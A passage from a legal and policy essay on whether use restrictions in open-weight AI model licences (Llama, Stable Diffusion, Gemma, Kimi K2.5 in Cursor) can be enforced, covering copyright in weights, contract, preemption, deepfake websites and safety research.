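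The duty to delete could be expensive for a company that has adapted the model. Meta's Llama 3 licence gave users ownership of their own modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. But a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular job) still consists largely of what Meta supplied, so the company would probably have to delete its fine-tuned version too.

Meta has described the policy as a safety measure. In 2024 a US government agency asked whether open models could make AI less fair in areas such as healthcare and policing. Meta replied that it had published guides to responsible use and that its policy for Llama 2 prohibited specific high-risk uses. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, quote this reply in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) as an example of developers'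 faith in their terms. They think much of this faith is misplaced.

### Meta's newer models

The licence now applies mainly to older models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family, as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. Meta returned to open weights in August with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which imposes no use restrictions. In a blog post, *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the change from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

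In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a tool for coding and for agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) reports that the model received extra safety training before release. Meta still offers Llama 3 and Llama 4, and tells developers who fine-tune them that the community licence and use policy apply. Many products and modified models therefore still depend on these terms.

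### Copyright in the weights

Terminating a Llama licence gives Meta a copyright claim only if copyright protects the weights. Henderson and Lemley think US courts will probably find that it does not.

Henderson and Lemley mainly argue that no human writes the weights. American copyright requires a human author, and in 2023 the US Copyright Office applied that rule to pictures and text made with AI. It compared a person typing a prompt to someone instructing a commissioned artist, because the machine determines how the instructions are carried out. Henderson and Lemley see training a model as similar, because engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

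They also argue that weights are functional. US copyright does not cover a procedure or method of operation, however the author writes it down, and the weights are in effect the procedure that turns an input into an output.

A developer could answer that courts already protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, although people can't read that either. Someone who downloads Llama copies the whole file, whereas many of the software cases that copyright owners lost involved copying only a functional part of a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code translates something a programmer wrote, and weights do not. This seems right for most of what a model learns from the web, but less obviously so for a model whose behaviour depends heavily on thousands of examples that the developer's staff wrote and selected. A sympathetic judge might see enough human authorship in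 that.

Developers could also try to invoke copyright in the training data. They rarely own the individual texts, but American law can protect an original selection of other people's material. Taking everything available on the internet is not an original selection, and even copyright in a carefully chosen dataset would do little to protect the model unless the model were substantially similar to the dataset.

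Henderson and Lemley also mention that a developer could write a text of its own and train the model to memorise it, so that anyone who copied the weights would also copy the text. They doubt that a developer would try this in court, because authors suing AI companies also argue that models contain copies of their work. In November 2025 a Munich court accepted that argument in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, ruling that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models counted as copies. A developer in Germany might now be able to use the same reasoning against someone who copied its weights.

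Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model. But the software is fairly simple, and many other programs can run the same weights, so a user whose licence has ended could switch to one of those.

The position in Europe is similar. Schoenherr notes that programmers choose how many layers a model has and how its artificial neurons connect, but technical requirements limit those choices so much that they may not count as original. Training then sets the parameters. The firm concludes that licensors may not always be able to use copyright to enforce a model licence. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who reached similar conclusions about EU and Canadian law.

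EU law also has a separate right, which the United States lacks, for databases that took a substantial investment to make. A developer would struggle to claim this right for its weights, even though training a large model takes a substantial investment. The right covers collections of independent items that a user can look up one by one, and a single weight means nothing on its own. The EU's highest court also held in 2004 that money spent creating data, as opposed to collecting or checking it, does not count towards the required investment.

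Without copyright or a similar right, Meta would have to rely on what the user promised.

### Whether the user agreed

Ordinary American contract law is fairly generous to companies that publish terms online. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, distinguished three ways of presenting such terms. Users are bound by terms they must click to accept, but not by terms a site merely posts somewhere. If a notice near a button tells users that by continuing they accept the terms, the outcome depends on the details.

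Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official repository has to click to accept the licence, so Meta can probably show that they agreed to it. Meta would have more trouble showing this for people who got the files elsewhere. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing.

In January 2024 a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data, a web-scraping company, had breached Meta's terms by copying public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data could see those posts without logging in, and the court found that the terms did not govern what the company did while logged out.

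### Three cases on preemption

Even a user who clicked "I Accept" could argue preemption, the doctrine that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims, including contract claims, that imitate or conflict with it. If copyright law deliberately leaves something free for everyone to copy, a company arguably shouldn't be able to restrict copying through a standard-form contract. American courts disagree about how far preemption limits contracts, as the three cases below illustrate.

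In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and sold access to its listings online, although the licence in the box allowed only non-commercial use. The Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, enforced the licence even though copyright doesn't protect bare telephone listings. It reasoned that copyright restricts everyone, whereas a contract affects only the people who make it. Many courts have followed this approach, under which copyright law almost never overrides a contract.

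*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) reached the opposite result. Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions into search results, in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement. The Second Circuit, in New York, rejected the contract claim as preempted because Genius was trying to control copying, which federal copyright law governs. Other decisions have applied the same reasoning to material that copyright does not protect, so a developer can't avoid preemption by conceding that its weights have no copyright.

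The third case, *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), concerned posts that Bright Data had collected from the social network X and sold. Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, found that enforcing X's terms would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve, and wrote that X wanted to "entrench its own private copyright system". He found that enforcement would let X exclude people from posts that belonged to its users, override fair use, and control material, such as user names and likes, that Congress had left free. He did not rely on the Copyright Act's express rule about equivalent claims.

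Henderson and Lemley think terms that bar people from using a model's outputs to train a competitor are the most likely to fail. Meta's Llama 2 licence had such a term, which resembles Genius's attempt to control copying. The term also looks hypocritical coming from an AI company, since these companies defend their own use of other people's writing as fair use.

Europe has no close equivalent to this doctrine. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), an airline had used its website's terms to restrict the use of its flight data. The EU's highest court held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, EU database law does not stop its owner from restricting its use by contract, though national law still might. A European developer without copyright may therefore have a better contract claim than an American one, if it can prove there was a contract.

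### The case for enforcing narrow restrictions

A ban on malware is more likely to survive preemption than a ban on competition. To avoid preemption, a contract claim generally needs an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying. Meta could argue that it encourages people to copy Llama and objects only to what a user did with it. A ban on impersonating real people protects privacy, and a ban on malicious code protects the public. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts may treat such restrictions differently, and that narrow and specific ones may survive.

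The paper gives an example in which a group uses ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign on social media, and OpenAI sues for breach of contract after the press blames the company. The group's replies to real users involve copying and publishing text that OpenAI doesn't own, which favours preemption by copyright law. But OpenAI's complaint is about deception and the damage to its own business, so a court could reasonably find that it is not a disguised copyright claim.

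Public policy also favours at least some of these terms. Judge Alsup accepted that privacy laws fall outside his reasoning, and restrictions that protect third parties have a similar purpose. He also said he was not concerned with contracts negotiated between two sophisticated parties. That would help Meta if it had negotiated separate terms with a large company, but not if the company had just clicked to accept the standard licence. Since the First Amendment limits what American legislators can prohibit, a private licence may be the only way to forbid some kinds of hate speech.

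Yet this last argument also shows why some people would rather the terms failed. If they held, a few large companies could decide what everyone else may use AI to say. Henderson and Lemley also worry that a blanket ban on medical uses would do more harm than good, and that companies would enforce their rules against competitors long before their rules against abuse. They would prefer legislators to outlaw harmful uses directly.

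Whether Meta can enforce a use restriction depends partly on where it sues. The Seventh Circuit would probably enforce a restriction that the Second Circuit might not. Llama's licence requires disputes to be heard in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, where the law is harder to predict. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim based on an implied promise to pay for an idea, but in 2024 it held that copyright law preempted a claim over how Google displayed other companies' websites. Judge Alsup's ruling came from a trial court, so other judges in California don't have to follow it.

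As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, even where the misuse was obvious. They suggest that one reason, apart from cost, is that AI companies collect enormous amounts of text from websites whose terms forbid it. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce online terms strictly would set a precedent that those websites could use against it. If it lost, it would weaken the terms other developers rely on. Both risks give developers a reason not to sue, which lowers e in the formula and leaves w uncertain.

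### People who never agreed, and the LLaMA leak

Under the rule of privity, a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a student accepts Meta's licence, downloads Llama and reposts it online without the licence, and someone else uses that copy for fraud. Meta may have a claim against the student for leaving out the licence, but it probably has no contract with the fraudster.

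Copyright would solve this problem because it binds people who never signed anything. If the fraudster denied accepting the licence, they would be admitting that they had no permission to copy the model. Open-source programmers rely on this when they enforce licences that nobody has signed. Without copyright, a person can deny accepting the licence without weakening their legal position.

Courts have occasionally enforced terms that come with software and appear on screen for each new user. A file of weights doesn't normally display anything, and anyone can pass it on without including the licence.

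Henderson and Lemley also find little help in laws that don't depend on an agreement. The main federal anti-hacking law punishes people who get into parts of a computer system that are closed to them, but someone who strips the safety training out of a downloaded model already has the entire model on their own machine. Trade secret law doesn't help much either, since a company that publishes its weights has not kept them secret.

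Meta learned early how hard it is to control people who haven't agreed to its licence. In February 2023 it offered the first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied and agreed to use it for non-commercial research. Within about a week, somebody posted the weights online, where anyone could download them without applying. In March Meta began sending takedown notices to hosts of unofficial copies under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing material. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices.

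A takedown notice costs almost nothing to send, and a website will usually comply without deciding whether the sender owns a copyright. Whether copyright protects model weights therefore hardly matters until someone objects. If the person who posted the material files a formal objection, the website can put it back unless the sender goes to court within about two weeks. In court, Meta would have had to prove that copyright protects weights. It may have stopped sending notices for that reason, or because there were too many copies to chase. The notices could not remove the copies already on people's computers.

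### What a court could award

Suppose Meta overcomes these obstacles and proves that a company used Llama to write malware. Because Meta gave the model away, its main loss would be damage to its reputation, which is hard to measure. Henderson and Lemley say it is not obvious what remedy an AI company could seek.

Meta's most useful remedy would probably be a court order requiring the company to delete the model and stop using it. American courts generally order a party to keep a promise only when money would not be an adequate remedy, and this would be easier for Meta to show because its loss would be hard to calculate. A company that ignored the order could be fined for contempt of court. If it obeyed, it would have to replace the model, which might be cheap or might mean rebuilding its product.

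The following figures are invented to show how the legal doubts would combine if Meta had already found the user and decided to sue in the United States.

| Chance that | Company that clicked "I Accept" | User of an unofficial copy |
|---|---|---|
| The user agreed to the licence | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| The contract claim survives preemption | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Meta proves the forbidden use | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **The contract claim succeeds (w)** | **0.38** | **0.04** |
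| Copyright protects the weights | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **A copyright claim succeeds (w)** | **0.12** | **0.15** |

Meta's contract claim is more than nine times as likely to succeed against the company as against the user of the unofficial copy, entirely because the company clicked to accept the licence. Its copyright claim is slightly stronger against the user, because Meta would not have to prove a forbidden use by someone who never had a licence.

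If replacing the model would cost the company $2 million, its expected loss from the contract claim is $760,000. Defending the case might cost another $1 million whatever the outcome, so more than half of the total expected loss doesn't depend on Meta winning. Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may obey the terms for this reason, even if those users would probably win in court. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that the law would not enforce.

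But the company only has to pay these costs if Meta sues. If Meta has a 0.3 chance of noticing the breach and a 0.05 chance of then going to court, the expected loss falls from $1.76 million to $26,400. A cautious legal department might still decide that no product is worth the risk, particularly since a letter from Meta would alarm investors and customers long before a trial. But a company that has noticed how rarely developers sue might accept the risk.

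### ChatBIT

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a military tool called ChatBIT. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, had described it in a paper that June. They had further trained an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions to help commanders make decisions. Reuters could not confirm how capable it was. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at a state-owned aviation company who had used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare.

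The researchers named Llama in their own paper as the model they had used for military work, so anyone who read it could detect this breach without access to anybody's computer. In the formula, p was effectively 1 from the day somebody at Meta heard of the paper.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also played down the importance of a single outdated model, given how much China was already spending on AI. Three days later it announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Meta could waive the ban on military use for users it approved of because the ban was its own rule.

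Meta could have sent the institutions a notice ending whatever licence they had and telling them to delete the model. It could also have sued in California. But it would first have had to show that the researchers had accepted a licence. If their base model was the original LLaMA, they could have used a leaked copy without agreeing to anything. The Academy of Military Science is part of a foreign state, so it could probably have claimed immunity. Even if Meta had won, it would have had to persuade a Chinese court to enforce an American order against the Chinese army.

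So L was close to zero for these researchers, whatever an American judge might have thought about preemption. They put their names to the paper, so they don't seem to have been afraid of the licence. They may never have read it, or may have realised that Meta could do nothing to them. An American defence contractor that published a similar paper without Meta's permission would have had more reason to worry, because Meta could sue it in an American court.

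The researchers also had little to gain from Llama in particular. By the time their paper appeared, Alibaba had released several capable Qwen models with open weights. If Meta's licence had deterred them, they could have built much the same tool on Qwen.

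## Stable Diffusion: misuse that continued and lawful use that stopped

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. Its developers released the weights in August 2022, and anyone with a good gaming computer could run them. People soon began using the model to make fake sexual images of real women. Meta could do little about the army researchers behind ChatBIT, because an American court order would have had no effect on them. Many of those misusing Stable Diffusion were easier to take legal action against. They ran public websites that advertised the service and charged for it, and some were American companies.

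### How a Responsible AI Licence works

The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a Responsible AI Licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). CompVis is a university research group in Munich that helped develop the model. The licence lets anyone use, change and share the model for free, but forbids eleven kinds of use. Users may not use it to break the law, exploit children, harass or defame people, or spread falsehoods to hurt someone. They also may not use it to give medical advice, make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, or predict whether someone will commit a crime.

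Anyone who passes the model on has to pass on these restrictions too. Suppose an artist trains Stable Diffusion further on her own drawings and publishes the result. She can choose a different licence for her version, but it must include the same restrictions as an enforceable term. She also has to tell her users about the restrictions and give them a copy of the original licence. A company that offers the model through a website has similar duties, and so does a developer who uses pictures generated by Stable Diffusion to train another model to imitate it.

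It is uncertain whether CompVis could sue one of the artist's users for breaking the rules. In his Stanford CRFM study of acceptable use policies, Kevin Klyman cites an argument that it could not, and that the artist has no duty to enforce the restrictions herself. Her users may not know about the restrictions. A screenshot in Henderson and Lemley's paper shows that Stability AI, the company that backed Stable Diffusion, ran a Hugging Face page offering one of its own models without a link to any terms.

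Stable Diffusion's licence, unlike Llama's, has no clause that ends a user's rights for misuse. The copyright permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Only the patent permission can end, and only if the user files a patent suit over the model, much as under Apache 2.0. CompVis could argue that someone who harasses people with the model never had permission to do so, because the licence grants its rights "subject to" its terms. The harasser would point to the word "irrevocable". So the threat behind the licence is a lawsuit, in which CompVis would face the same doubts about copyright and contract that Meta would face over Llama.

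### "Remotely or otherwise"

The licensor also reserves the right to restrict misuse "(remotely or otherwise)", update the model electronically and change its output through updates. The licence of BigCode, a research collaboration that builds code-writing models, has almost the same term, according to ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts. The term makes sense for a model that runs on the licensor's own servers, but a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion is a file of numbers that never contacts CompVis, and the licence doesn't require users to install anything that would.

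Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, who first promoted these licences, proposed stronger enforcement powers in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022). Their sample licence allowed the licensor to terminate it after a forbidden use, then disable the software through "pre-installed or then installed disabling instructions" and take possession of every copy. Such instructions might work in a program that contains them, but a user could load the weights into a program without them.

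CompVis also asks users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version of the model. In theory, a developer could use this term to withdraw a harmful ability by publishing a version that lacks it. Stability AI filtered most sexual content out of the training images for version 2, released in November 2022, but many users stayed with the older version, which still worked.

Google used nearly the same wording for its open-weight Gemma models. The *Gemma Terms of Use* allow Google to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms, so it can act on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Google may also terminate the agreement for any breach, and the user must then delete every copy. Google could enforce this against a customer who runs Gemma on its cloud service, but it has no way to enforce it against someone who runs the model on a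 laptop.

Newer Gemma models don't have the term. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, whose only termination clause is for patent suits. The announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), said developers could now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* still presents Gemma 4 as the company's most capable open family. The old terms continue to apply to earlier versions.

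Google probably gave up very little. It had counted more than 400 million Gemma downloads by April 2026 and more than a billion by August (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse*). Many are presumably repeat downloads by the same people or by automated systems, but there are still far too many copies for Google to find, let alone restrict.

### How common use restrictions are

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Licences with use restrictions made up 12.1%, apparently of the licensed models, and open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 made up 61.5%. That works out at about 79,000 models with use restrictions, or less than 5% of all repositories.

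An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the share of restricted models grew from almost nothing in mid-2022 to more than 20% within 18 months. Their number has kept growing since, but their share seems to have fallen, unless the two studies counted differently.

Some small developers still want these licences. McDuff and colleagues ran a free website where people could assemble their own from 25 restrictions, ten of them compulsory. Users created 308 licences in 14 months, and most often chose the type that limits a model to research. Few of these developers could afford to investigate a breach or go to court.

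Even McDuff and colleagues, who support use restrictions, call the tools for tracking whether users obey these licences "severely lacking". Automated scanners can find restricted code inside another program, but they are much worse at showing what somebody does with it. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers could use hidden marks to trace models and their outputs, and that the public could report violations. They also mention a technical alternative: making a model perform badly in dangerous areas before releasing it.

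Several major model families had no use restrictions by May 2025, among them Mistral's models, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but then released R1 under the MIT licence. Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Glimmer have since joined them. However, VentureBeat's *Google releases Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0* reports that Alibaba has become less open with some of its latest Qwen models. Anyone who objects to use restrictions can still easily find a capable model without them.

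### The argument from legal review

Supporters of these licences expect companies' own lawyers to do most of the enforcement, since they don't expect developers to catch many violators. Suppose an engineer at an insurance company wants a restricted model to decide claims automatically. Before she can use it, a company lawyer reads the licence and finds a ban on fully automated decisions that damage people's legal rights. He doesn't know whether a court would enforce the ban or whether the developer would ever sue, but he gains nothing by taking the risk and will be blamed if it goes wrong. So he tells the engineer to have a person make the final decision, and the licence changes what the company does without the developer ever learning of the plan.

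Contractor and colleagues argue that companies will probably enforce use restrictions on themselves to avoid expensive litigation. They add that organisations deploying high-risk AI already review licences strictly. Klyman also expects private firms to comply, and points out that most users don't want to make forbidden content, so a policy can encourage responsible use even if nobody enforces it. Even Henderson and Lemley grant that fear of a lawsuit can deter firms that would win it. The group that promotes Responsible AI Licences says on an explanatory page, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, that the restrictions deter misuse without active enforcement because the licensor could always decide to enforce them.

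The argument fits some of Stable Diffusion's restrictions well. The organisations that automate decisions about people, sell medical software or try to predict crime are companies and public bodies acting under their own names. If the licence stopped a firm from building a crime-prediction tool, outsiders would probably never hear about it, so the absence of court cases doesn't show that the restrictions have failed.

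It doesn't show that they have worked, either. None of these writers measured how often a legal department changed a plan because of a model licence. The noncompete research makes the effect plausible, but those workers usually could not escape the clause by choosing a different contract, whereas a company can choose a different model. According to VentureBeat, the older Gemma models' use restrictions, and terms that Google could change at will, pushed many corporate teams towards Mistral or Qwen. Klyman had suggested in 2024 that cautious lawyers might respond like this.

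If the insurer switches to Qwen and uses it to automate its decisions, its customers are no better off. Another insurer that never planned to automate anything may also switch, just to save its lawyers' time.

The argument also applies only to users who have lawyers, or who at least read the terms. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), an essay on the licence, says that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well on its own, but only on people who can be identified and held to account, and who recognise the threat when they read it. Klyman doubts that use policies fundamentally change the average person's behaviour. Contractor and colleagues themselves write that licences "are only useful if they are enforced", and warn that unenforced ones could let developers look ethical with little effort. In Klyman's sample, developers of open models listed an average of 24.5 forbidden uses, compared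 with 20 for developers of closed models. One explanation he offers is that a developer gives up less by adding a rule it can't enforce.

### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image of a real person naked or having sex. To make one with Stable Diffusion, someone can train a small add-on from a few dozen photographs of a woman, which lets the model draw her in any scene. They can combine the add-on with a version of the model that other people have trained on pornography. Customers who don't want to do this themselves can upload a picture of a clothed woman to a website and pay for a fake nude.

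In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites. By the city's count, people visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. The count is only a rough guide to the misuse of Stable Diffusion, because a visit doesn't always produce an image and the sites could use other open models. But it shows that the business had grown very large two years after the licence prohibited harassment.

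Henderson and Lemley regard these images as a perfect test case for use restrictions, since the terms of Stable Diffusion and similar models almost always prohibit them. Yet they found no private lawsuit against the many people who used the models this way. They attribute the absence of lawsuits more to doubts about enforceability than to the cost of suing, because the largest AI companies can afford lawyers, some lawyers might take such cases for free, and a court might order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees.

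The cost of enforcement may have mattered more for the original Stable Diffusion than for a model from Google or Meta. The copyright notice on its licence names two researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, "and contributors". They had given the model away, and suing a website operator would have been expensive and brought them little except publicity about how people used the model. Contractor and colleagues had foreseen that volunteers would struggle to enforce their licences, and proposed that developers publish lists of violations and share pro bono lawyers.

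The licence's wording would also have caused some difficulty, because it never mentions sexual images. A licensor would have had to prove harassment, defamation or a breach of some law. A website could reply that its customers chose the pictures, but the licence requires anyone who offers the model to others to make those users obey its restrictions, and a site that advertises fake nudes is plainly not trying to do that.

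These websites advertised, so the chance of detection, p in the deterrence formula, was close to 1. Deterrence failed because e, the chance that the licensor would act, was negligible. An operator who read the licence carefully and then looked for lawsuits would have found no reason to stop.

San Francisco sued the operators under California's unfair competition law rather than the licence. That law allows a city attorney to seek civil penalties and an injunction, so the city did not have to prove that anyone owned copyright in the weights or that the operators had agreed to any terms. By mid-2025, according to the city attorney's office, the city had settled with one company, and about ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. A site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else, and an operator can start again under another name. Even so, the suit visibly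 affected these sites within a year, and there is no sign that the licence ever affected them.

Criminal law applies to some of the worst uses. US prosecutors have brought cases against people who used AI to make sexual images of children, which are illegal whatever a licence permits. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to knowingly publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent.

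### Model hosts and payment companies

Many people who made these images got their add-ons from Civitai, a website for sharing image models that was backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The news site 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people were using Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company partly attributed the ban to new laws in the United States and Europe.

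Civitai told its users that it had to remove the models that week to continue talks with specialist payment firms, according to 404 Media. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted pornography and models of celebrities because of pressure from payment processors.

Unlike a licensor, a payment company doesn't need to prove in court that anyone broke a rule. It can decline to do business with a site, which then loses income from all its customers, including those who only make landscape images. In the formula, e and L are both high, and w hardly matters.

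404 Media expected Civitai's ban to hamper the makers of these images significantly, at least for a time. That seems right for people who relied on Civitai to find a ready-made model of a particular woman. The ban would do less to stop someone who had already downloaded a model or knew how to train one. Civitai also gave uploaders brief access to their models before deleting them, so they could save copies and post them elsewhere.

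The ban was also broad, covering models of people who had consented to them and models used only for harmless jokes. Tensor.Art's restrictions affected pornography that showed no real person. Payment companies can stop some misuse that licensors can't, but they also stop lawful work, and the artists who lose that work can't appeal to a court.

### Civitai and Stability AI's licences

A year before it banned models of real people, Civitai removed models because of a licence. In June 2024 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with a separate licence for commercial users. Civitai soon suspended every model based on Stable Diffusion 3, and models that other people had trained on images made with it. It archived the ones already on the site, so nobody could download them or generate images with them there, according to Landian News' *Civitai Halts All Stable Diffusion 3 Model Releases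 Amid Copyright Concerns*.

Civitai worried about how much Stability AI claimed to control. The licence seemed to cover models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 3, and even unrelated models trained partly on images the model had generated. Stability AI was also short of money, and Landian News' *Stability AI Announces New License Agreement* reports that Civitai feared a future buyer might assert these rights over existing work. Late that month Civitai published emails in which Stability AI had apparently said that people who downloaded a modified version would need permission too.

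Stability AI replaced its commercial licence within weeks, conceding in its *License Update* that the licence had caused "confusion and concern". According to its introduction, the new licence, dated 5 July 2024, made the models free for research, for non-commercial use, and for commercial use by anyone with annual revenue below $1 million. Facebook had similarly backed down over React's licence after lawful users avoided terms that it had never enforced against them.

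This episode is weaker evidence against use restrictions than it may seem. Civitai objected to claims about ownership and payment, not to a ban on harassment. It also gave up little by suspending the models, since Stability AI admitted that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had fallen short of its users' expectations. A host might have accepted the same terms for a more popular model.

Stability AI changed its acceptable use policy to forbid sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. Civitai said in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it had worked until the deadline to find a way to limit the disruption. It then removed Stability AI's core models from its online image generator, without Stability AI having to sue. This is probably the clearest sign in the history of Stable Diffusion that a licensor's rules can change what someone does with a model.

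But the user that changed its behaviour was a known company with investors, and the new rule covered lawful pornography as well as deepfakes. People with copies on their own computers could ignore the rule. The website operators whom San Francisco sued had been breaking the older rules for years and had less to lose by breaking another.

Because lawful users greatly outnumber people who would misuse a model, a licence that deters even a small share of lawful users can prevent far more lawful use than misuse. Suppose 10,000 people consider using a model, and 100 of them want to harass somebody. If the licence deters 5% of the lawful users and 2% of the harassers, it deters 495 lawful users and two harassers. Even if it deterred half of the harassers, it would deter about ten lawful users for each one.

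Those figures are invented, and the two losses aren't equally serious. A lawful user who avoids the model is usually just inconvenienced, while a victim may suffer for years from a single set of images. A developer could reasonably accept inconveniencing lawful users if the harassers gave up. But harassers can switch to another model as easily as lawful users can, and then the licence has caused inconvenience without protecting the victim.

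### Research on whether models are safe

Switching models doesn't help some safety researchers. To find out whether a criminal could get Llama to write malware, they have to test Llama itself, and may have to remove its safeguards. Henderson and Lemley point out that Meta's Llama 3.2 ban on removing safeguards makes no exception for good-faith research. They warn that such terms can discourage researchers while doing nothing to stop criminals. Researchers are much more likely than criminals to obey because they publish under their own names and have employers that worry about lawsuits.

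Whether a licence restricts research can depend on its wording. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids users to generate false information "with the purpose of harming others". A researcher who does so to test how easily the model produces false information has no such purpose, and probably doesn't breach the licence. Meta's ban on removing safeguards applies whether or not the user intends harm.

It is hard to know how much research these terms have prevented, because abandoned experiments usually go unpublished and the evidence is mostly researchers' own accounts. There are still grounds for concern. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of breaking terms against training one model on another's outputs. Klyman cites a review of seven major developers with use policies, which found that none gave researchers a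 comprehensive exemption. He adds that some developers release research models without use restrictions because the restrictions might deter people from testing them.

Researchers have asked for safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who test models in good faith. A company that hosts its own model would have to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts. For an open-weight model, a promise not to sue or terminate the licence would cover most of the risk.

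The US Justice Department and some researchers also asked the Copyright Office for an exemption from the federal law against breaking digital locks. The Office declined in 2024, saying researchers didn't need one because getting around a model's safeguards doesn't break that law. That gave researchers one less reason to fear, but they could still face a contract claim, which only the developer can rule out.

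A developer worried that criminals would claim to be researchers could limit the promise to people who report what they find and don't release anything dangerous. It would give up little by making this limited promise, since developers haven't been suing the criminals anyway.

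## Cursor and Kimi K2.5: finding a model inside a product

Civitai listed the models it offered by name, so Stability AI could easily see that the site was using its work. Other companies build on open weights and sell the result under a new name, so the developer has to find out that its model is being used before it can enforce its licence. In March 2026 Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, launched a model without saying that it had started from one by Moonshot AI, but the model's origin became public within a few hours.

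### How the base model became public

Cursor belongs to Anysphere, which investors had valued at $29.3 billion. On 19 March, Anysphere launched Composer 2, a programming model, to more than a million daily users. Its announcement mentioned "continued pretraining" and reinforcement learning, two ways of training an existing model further. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* points out that the announcement did not mention whose model that was.

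VentureBeat reports that a developer who posts as Fynn identified the model behind Composer 2 by sending Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and records what passes through. One outgoing request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that Moonshot had released in January, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 too, so the method worked only because of an oversight.

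Moonshot's head of pretraining also posted that Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes, matched Kimi's. The post, which later disappeared according to VibecodedThis, may be why The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees, rather than Fynn, with the discovery.

Lee Robinson, who runs developer education at Cursor, confirmed the link to Kimi within hours. He said only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to do better with the next model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) openly names Kimi K2.5 and explains that the company chose it after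 testing candidates on coding knowledge, among other things.

### What the licence required

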